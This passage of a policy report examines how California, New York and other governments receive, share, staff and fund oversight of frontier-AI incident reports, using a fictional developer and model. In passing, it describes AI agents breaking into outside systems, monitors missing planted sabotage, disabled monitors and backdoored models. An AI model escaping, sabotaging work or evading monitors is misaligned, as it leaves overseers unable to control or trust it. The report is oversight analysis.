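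Because guidance documents qualify, California could make voluntary federal guidance binding on any company that chose it. But the federal standard does not have to require reports to California, so if Cal OES approved one that sent reports only to Washington, it might not learn of the incidents it is supposed to review. New York avoided this problem by requiring developers that use the federal route to send DIGIT a copy when they report to federal authorities. Cal OES can prevent it by refusing to approve any standard until the federal government agrees to forward the reports.

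Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) finds that Illinois would accept equivalent federal rules for incident reports, safety frameworks and audits, while California and New York would accept them only for incident reports. Larkmoor would still have to send its quarterly summaries to Cal OES and DIGIT.

The federal government offers little that these states could approve. CIRCIA is not yet in force and covers cyber incidents at critical-infrastructure operators, while the White House Accord's planned standards cover companies' internal controls.

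### The dispute over state laws

The Trump administration wants Congress to pass a federal law that would preempt, or override, state AI laws. According to CSIS, its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended limiting AI funding to states with burdensome rules. Congress had just considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge such laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a light national law that would preempt existing and future state AI laws.

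The order cannot preempt state laws by itself. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that a challenge would need further action by an agency or a court. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois enacted its law the following July. Neither the order nor the task force has displaced the three frontier laws.

The states' best reply is that Congress has passed no frontier AI statute for their laws to conflict with. If it did, courts could find that the statute implicitly overrides state laws that obstruct it. Morrison Foerster points out that the provisions accepting federal reports would weaken the argument for an implicit override, because a developer could satisfy both governments with one report. Those provisions would not help the states if Congress wrote an explicit preemption clause.

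The task force could argue instead that the state laws burden interstate commerce. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected that argument against a California law on how farmers raise pigs, including pigs in other states. A challenge to a reporting requirement would probably be harder to win.

The political argument is about duplication. A White House official told Newsday that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Governor Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions".

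Policy groups disagree too. The Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) objects that New York added friction by regulating the same risks as California. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) replies that the RAISE Act harmonises with SB 53. Both wrote before New York's March amendment, which strengthened Carnegie's case. A company can now write one incident report and send it to all three states within the 72-hour deadline. State rules may become more of a patchwork if New York passes its stricter "RAISE Act 2.0" or other states write different rules.

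### Bills in Congress

Two federal bills would give Washington more information about frontier models. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers access to code and weights. The other, introduced in the House on 25 June 2026, would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Developers could have to report a capability before it led to any incident. If Larkmoor found that L-9 could break into company networks, for example, it could have to report this even if L-9 had never escaped. But a law that covered only capabilities would not count as equivalent to the states' rules on incidents, so the states would keep collecting incident reports.

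A third bill, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. An official who received an alarming report would then at least know that the company could act on it.

These bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms may improve the prospects of a reporting law and makes preemption without federal duties less likely, though Trump can still veto bills. WilmerHale expects more congressional oversight in the coming year (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

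### One federal recipient or several

A federal office would be better able to understand many of the reports. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the federal government, has agreements to examine unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Someone who has already tested a model can judge a report about it better than an emergency planner unfamiliar with it. A single office could also notice that a bank, a utility and a hospital had all reported the same fault.

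In July, the administration was considering an independent body to vet top AI models with input from the industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The body would be modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. It could also receive incident reports, though developers might gain too much influence over how it interpreted them.

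The main argument for sending reports to several offices is that any one office can misjudge or ignore a report. In September, Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", and officials under a president with that view may be slow to act. If each office had a 60 percent chance of recognising an important report, a single office would miss it 40 percent of the time. Three offices judging independently would all miss it only 6.4 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). The real benefit would be smaller, because all three would read the same report, and a vague one could mislead them all.

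CSIS argues instead that states are useful test beds and that Congress should build on what they learn. Doing so would be harder if states no longer received the reports.

Sharing reports can also help governments catch inconsistent statements. WilmerHale advises companies to check that their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. If Larkmoor told California that experts read 35 percent of AI-written code changes and told Brussels 60 percent, only someone who saw both documents would notice.

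Sharing reports with more offices makes developers less candid, because the reports are more likely to reach a prosecutor. The New York attorney general's new AI unit will investigate potential harms as well as enforce the law, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

A single form sent to several offices at once would probably work best, because most of the burden on companies comes from differing definitions and deadlines rather than from sending the report to another office. The money-services report already works this way, and New York's rule on federal copies would too. Any rule against using near-miss reports as evidence would have to bind every office that receives them.

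### Foreign governments and classified findings

*Trust but Verify* expects many governments to want reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders, wherever its developer is based. The existing agreements between AI safety institutes don't provide for such reports. Britain and the United States agreed in 2024 to work together on testing and share information about models' capabilities and risks. An international network of institutes, launched the same year, also focuses on research and testing methods. Officials could mention an incident through either channel, but neither agreement sets a deadline for passing on a company's report.

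The EU has a clearer legal route. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an arrangement that protects it adequately. There is a precedent in medicines regulation. Since 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration has been able to share full inspection reports, including trade secrets, with the European Commission and the EU's medicines agency. A similar agreement with CAISI would be the simplest way to share reports between the EU and the US government, but it would not by itself let CAISI pass anything on to California.

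National-security classification can block sharing even when everyone has agreed to it. Federal officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so sending Larkmoor's report to Washington would not make California's copy secret. But they could classify CAISI's own tests of L-9, or intelligence that a foreign state had stolen its weights. Only people with security clearances and a need for that information could then see it. California might have Larkmoor's reassuring summary and never learn that a federal test contradicted it.

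Export controls could also make it harder to share reports with foreign regulators. On 12 June 2026, according to CSIS, the federal government blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. That directive did not cover reports about the models, but a report with enough technical detail might raise the same concern. A short warning that named the model, the kind of failure and the systems at risk would be easier to send abroad than the full report.

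Each report could also list the other governments that the developer has told about the incident. DIGIT could require this by regulation, and Cal OES could add an optional question to its portal. If Larkmoor listed the AI Office, a California official would know whom to call in Brussels, even if the report could not be shared.

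## The staff, skills and money each regime needs

For 2026–27, Governor Newsom asked the legislature for two posts and $618,000 a year so that Cal OES could receive incident reports and confidential summaries under SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). For comparison, the same list of requests included three posts and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan to rescue household pets in evacuations. Cal OES has 1,914 posts in all.

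Working out whether a developer has lost control of a model takes far more staff than running a portal, which two people may be able to do.

### Six functions

Larkmoor's fictional quarterly report on L-9 would create six kinds of work. Someone has to take in the report and check whether any company has failed to send one. Someone has to sort it and notice that experts now read 35 percent of AI-written changes, down from 90 percent. A specialist has to judge whether a monitor that misses 12 of 200 planted sabotage attempts is unusually bad. The office has to store the file where competitors and foreign spies can't reach it. An investigator may need to sample Larkmoor's logs. The office also needs the legal power to demand those logs or order a change.

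A gap in any of these can make the others useless. Lawyers won't use strong powers on a problem that nobody has recognised, and even a brilliant analyst at Cal OES could not make Larkmoor answer a question.

| Regime | Functions it needs | What existing agencies already have | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration, frameworks and release reports | Intake, sorting, technical judgment, legal power | DIGIT has a portal, rule-making power and its department's lawyers | Technical judgment |
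| Confidential reports on internal models | All six, with very secure storage | Cal OES has a portal and must restrict access | Technical judgment, power to ask questions |
| Incident reports | All six, at any hour | Cal OES has emergency staff, cyber analysts and links to the FBI | Technical judgment, power to investigate |
| Audits and model tests | Technical judgment, secure storage, investigation, legal power | The AI Office has the powers; the British and American institutes have testers | Testers in Brussels, powers in London and Washington |
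| Reports on computing power | Intake, sorting, secure storage, investigation, legal power | The Bureau of Industry and Security licenses chip exports and investigates violations | A reporting duty for training in the United States |
| Supervision of data centres and suppliers | All six | Financial supervisors have inspectors; Ofcom will get similar powers | Knowledge of AI models |
| Reports from operators that use AI | Intake, sorting, technical judgment, investigation | Energy, bank and health regulators know their sectors | Questions about AI, and staff who understand the answers |

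Technical judgment is the function most often missing because it is the hardest to carry over from older work. Emergency offices already take calls overnight, and bank regulators already protect confidential information, but neither has had much reason to employ someone who can read an AI agent's logs and tell deception from a software fault.

### What California and New York have

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but California's budget year starts on 1 July, so even if the legislature granted Newsom's request in full, the money would have arrived only nine days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Committee staff recommended in March that legislators hold the request open, so the figures are the governor's estimate of what the work required, not a count of the people Cal OES has hired.

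According to the transcript of the August hearing in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), the office's cybersecurity centre had opened the portal and, after the summer's breakouts, briefed developers on their duties under SB 53. It was still writing its procedures for responding to serious reports. When Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan asked whether any reports had come through the portal, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES described talks with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not identify any report. Snow said the centre was also trying to improve security at California's more than 1,300 water districts.

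Newsom requested eight new posts for SB 53 work at California's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs. They would cost $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million after that. A 2025 cost estimate from the California Legislature describes a team of the same size, made up of attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, with outside consultants. The department said it could not absorb the cost. None of those job titles suggests a specialist in testing AI models.

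That estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, which would also have had the department receive and review incident reports. Late amendments gave the job of receiving the reports to Cal OES, and the bill's cost analysis never included what Cal OES would need.

New York started later but has more secure funding, because large developers must pay for DIGIT. Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, 102 days before the RAISE Act takes effect. Spangler reports that Gilman is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. His background suits the office's first job, which is to register companies and check their filings, but judging whether a model's deception has materially increased catastrophic risk requires different skills.

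DIGIT can also draw on its parent, the Department of Financial Services, which collected $575 million in penalties over five years, according to *New York financial regulator marks 15 years, cites consumer recoveries* (2026). The department therefore knows how to build a case against a large company, but its experience is with banks and insurers, where examiners have decades of accounting rules to apply.

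The attorney general's new AI unit was still hiring in November, EconoTimes reports. Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. Its duties beyond frontier models include enforcing laws on chatbots that talk to suicidal users, chatbot features that may harm children, and fake intimate images, according to StateScoop. Because those cases have identifiable victims, a small unit could reasonably put them ahead of a dispute about the wording of a safety framework.

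Other states have few staff to lend. StateScoop cites a November survey by the association of state chief information officers, in which 56 percent of respondents had no dedicated AI budget and 75 percent called insufficient staffing a major challenge. The respondents mostly manage AI inside state government and don't regulate developers, but they recruit from the same small pool of candidates as regulators do.

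### Brussels, London and Washington

In 2025, the European Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff. That is many more than either state has, but the office also funds research and promotes the use of AI in industry, so only some of its staff supervise general-purpose models. They must handle notifications, model reports, incident reports and the answers to the requests for information that the office sent in August.

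Britain's AI Security Institute can't compel developers to do anything, but it is well staffed. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It advertised research posts at up to about £145,000, roughly equal to the $195,200 maximum on the ordinary US federal pay scale that year. Leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times as much once shares are included, yet the institute has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It probably helps that the institute offers early access to unreleased models, which an office that only reads summaries can't do.

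Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the institute that later became CAISI. A draft bill called the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year, according to StateScoop. That would only set a ceiling, and Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. The draft would also preempt state AI laws, so states might stop receiving reports that could help a well-funded federal testing centre decide what to test.

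CISA lost almost a third of its staff in 2025, going from about 3,400 employees to about 2,400, while preparing for the largest reporting duty in its history. When it proposed the CIRCIA rule in 2024, it expected about 210,000 reports over eleven years, at a cost to the federal government of roughly $1.2 billion. That is about $5,700 per report, including the computer systems needed to handle them.

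### How many people the reports would occupy

An office's workload depends on how many reports arrive, how long each takes to sort, and how many lead to an investigation. The estimate below covers one state office overseeing ten large developers, which together send 40 quarterly summaries a year. The other inputs are assumptions. An investigation takes 300 hours, or about four weeks for two people, and a full-time employee has 1,600 working hours a year after holidays, training and meetings.

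| Type of report | Reports a year | Hours to sort each | Share investigated | Total hours | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly summaries | 40 | 16 | None | 640 | 0.4 |
| Critical safety incidents | 10 | 8 | Half | 1,580 | 1.0 |
| Messages from the public | 200 | 1 | None | 200 | 0.1 |
| **Total under present definitions** | 250 | | | 2,420 | 1.5 |
| Near misses from a fixed list | 210 | 8 | One in ten | 7,980 | 5.0 |
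| **Total with near misses** | 460 | | | 10,400 | 6.5 |

On these assumptions, Newsom's two posts at Cal OES would cover the present workload. The estimate allows generous time for incidents, since Cal OES has not acknowledged receiving any SB 53 report about the summer's breakouts. But checking the logs behind one in four summaries, at 300 hours each, would take almost two more people. Cal OES has no power to make such checks, and its workload should not be low for that reason.

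The estimate of near misses is based on Anthropic's test logs. After the breach of Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,000 of them and found three cases in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems. If ten developers each ran a million logged tests a year and had the same rate, they would find about 210 cases. But three cases are too few to give a reliable rate. Even if every company resembled Anthropic, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 620, and the extra staff needed would range from one person to 15. The number could also fall, because the three cases came from test environments that someone had connected to the internet by mistake, and companies can correct that. However, Anthropic searched for only one kind of near miss, and the fixed list would add others, including copied weights and disabled monitors.

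The definition of a reportable event affects staffing much more than any of these inputs. If the law covered every suspicious action that a developer blocked, the ten developers might send 260,000 reports a year, as in the earlier example. Sorting them at six minutes each would take 16 people, and investigating one in a thousand would take another 49. If the developers sent monthly totals instead, the regulator would receive 120 short tables a year and avoid nearly all of that work.

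Even a light workload needs a minimum team. Staffing one desk day and night for a year takes 8,760 hours, the work of five and a half people. Cal OES already has duty officers who can answer an urgent call, but they need to be able to call a specialist who understands AI models. Two specialists couldn't share that duty for long, because each needs sleep and holidays and will sometimes be ill. An office that received serious reports would therefore need perhaps four specialists on a rota, even if the reports were only enough work for one.

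### The price of a stronger regulator

The Department of Justice's request implies a rate of $275,000 a post, so 6.5 people would cost about $1.8 million a year. In its January review of a proposed ballot initiative, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated the cost of a much more powerful body, a California AI Safety Commission. Its seven members would have needed qualifications in fields such as AI safety or corporate governance. The commission would have registered frontier companies, reviewed their protection plans, certified them every year, investigated them and issued emergency orders. In limited circumstances, it could also have delayed an increase in a system's capabilities.

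The Legislative Analyst's Office expected this to cost "tens of millions of dollars annually". For example, $30 million would pay for about 110 posts at the Department of Justice's rate, or fewer if the commission competed with AI companies for specialists. Newsom requested a total of ten posts and $2.8 million for SB 53.

The initiative has not become law, but the recommendations the Governor of California announced in November would give the state several similar powers. Someone would have to write the baseline standards, check the independent testers' work and decide at short notice whether an emergency shutdown was justified. If the legislature adopts these powers, the commission's estimated cost is a better guide for the next budget than the cost of the two posts at Cal OES.

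### Fees on developers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a mature safety regulator that charges the industry it supervises. In 2024 it had about 2,800 staff and a budget of around $940 million, most of which it recovered through fees. Each operating reactor paid more than $5 million a year, and companies paid a little over $300 for each hour staff spent on their applications. The commission uses this money to keep inspectors at every nuclear plant.

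The nuclear comparison doesn't show that California needs 2,800 AI inspectors, because a reactor is a known hazard in a fixed place and the United States has 94 of them. The comparison is more useful for funding. Newsom wanted to pay for SB 53 from the state's general fund, where it competes with schools, prisons and other programs. New York's levy avoids that competition for money.

Under the failed California initiative, companies would have paid a registration fee and then a yearly charge of up to 0.5 percent of their California revenue. At the maximum rate, $6 billion in revenue would have raised $30 million. In some cases the charge would instead have depended on what a company spent on AI research in the state, so a start-up with large investors and few customers could also have paid. This would have been useful because current laws don't classify such companies as "large". The commission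 could have borrowed up to $10 million from the state to get started.

A charge on revenue is fairer than an equal fee. If ten developers split $30 million equally, each would pay $3 million. That is about 0.6 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, but a very small share for the largest companies.

An office funded by fees from only ten companies could lose a large part of its budget if one left or went bankrupt. The Legislative Analyst's Office also warned that companies might change their research or investment in California in response to the California initiative. Companies that fund a regulator also tend to press for lower fees. In 2019, Congress capped the yearly fee for a nuclear reactor at its 2015 level plus inflation. A legislature could reduce this pressure by fixing the fee in law for several years and letting the office keep a reserve. It should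 keep penalties out of the budget, because an office that needs them to pay salaries has a reason to find violations. The California initiative would have put civil penalties into the commission's fund.

### Shared technical centres

If California, New York and Illinois all adopted the list of near misses, the assumptions above imply they would need almost 20 people between them, largely to read the same documents. A shared team could do the technical work once and leave legal decisions to each state.

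Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal research centre east of San Francisco, is a possible host for California. The head of its infrastructure programme told the August hearing that the laboratory was building test facilities for AI systems. One is for attacking AI models to see how well they resist manipulation, and another is for measuring how much a model would help someone attack an energy system. Livermore also works on classified networks, so it could store sensitive material more securely than a new state office could.

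A shared team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory would probably be the cheapest way for states to get technical judgment, if the law lets them share confidential reports with the laboratory. But Livermore belongs to the US Department of Energy, so an administration that opposes state AI laws could tell it to stop the work. A university could host the team instead, but it would first need secure facilities. In either case, each state should keep at least one specialist of its own who can tell when the shared team has made a mistake.

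### Contractors and AI tools

Contractors can start sooner than permanent staff, and the European Commission has used them to strengthen the AI Office. In 2025 it offered about €9 million for outside help testing models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Contracting works best for defined tasks whose results officials can check.

Cal OES has had trouble with a much larger contract, to replace the state's emergency-call network. According to the Senate committee's agenda, it first expected to finish in 2022 at a five-year cost of $132 million. The state has spent $456.6 million since 2019, and Cal OES now expects to finish in 2030. It found faults hard to resolve with four suppliers involved, and the Legislative Analyst's Office said the project lacked close oversight. A telephone network has little in common with a model evaluation, but Cal OES would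 need in-house experts to supervise either one. Even with private auditors, an official must still decide whether to believe the audit.

AI tools could help most with the volume of reports. Suppose a model read the 260,000 reports of blocked actions and passed 1 percent to people, who spent half an hour on each. That would take 1,300 hours, less than one full-time post. But if 100 of the reports were important and the model passed on only 95 of them, people would never see the other five. Checking a random sample of the more than 257,000 discarded reports would almost certainly miss those five. The office would do better to plant realistic false reports and count how many the model missed, much as Larkmoor tests its own monitor.

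Choosing the tool is also difficult. Anthropic gives California's government credits and training for its models, and the state's security staff have put the models to good use, finding 40 vulnerabilities. Using an Anthropic model to sort reports about Anthropic, or sending a competitor's confidential summary to Anthropic's servers, would be much more concerning for Cal OES.

An office could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Hugging Face had to do so for another reason when it investigated the July attack. The Livermore witness said safeguards on commercial frontier models blocked the company from processing the attack data, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model. An incident office would receive similar data and could be blocked in the same way during an emergency. The witness also warned that models from untrusted sources can contain hidden backdoors,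 so the office should test its model and keep it off the internet.

### Dependence on industry staff

People with the right skills are already moving between government and the companies, including some who wrote *Trust but Verify*. At the August hearing, legislators learned about the companies' models from witnesses who had once worked in government cybersecurity. OpenAI's witness had spent most of a decade defending the British government's computers. Anthropic's had worked at CISA and at a centre that shares information on cyber threats with state and local governments.

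Regulators can benefit from hiring people who have worked at AI companies. A former OpenAI engineer would notice suspiciously vague parts of an incident report that a career government lawyer would probably miss. But the engineer might also go easy on former colleagues, own shares in the company or hope to return to it. Even without a corrupt motive, someone trained in one company's methods may regard them as normal and fail to ask about them.

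Secondments, in which an employer lends staff for a year or two, make this problem worse if the employer is a frontier developer. There are only about ten large developers, so almost every report would come from the secondee's employer or one of its competitors. A secondee barred from reading those reports could do little except train colleagues and help write templates. Academics and national-laboratory staff are better candidates because their employers have less at stake, though they too may take research money from AI companies.

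An office could require new permanent staff to sell their shares and stay off their former employer's cases for two years. It could also make departing staff wait a year before joining a company they had supervised. Each rule makes recruitment harder, and an office that pays a fraction of an industry salary can't add many. The one-year wait is probably the hardest for recruits to accept, because many young specialists will see a government post as a step towards a better-paid one. California could pay staff during that year. If four people on salaries of $200,000 left each year, that would cost $800,000, more than Newsom requested for all of Cal OES's work on SB 53.
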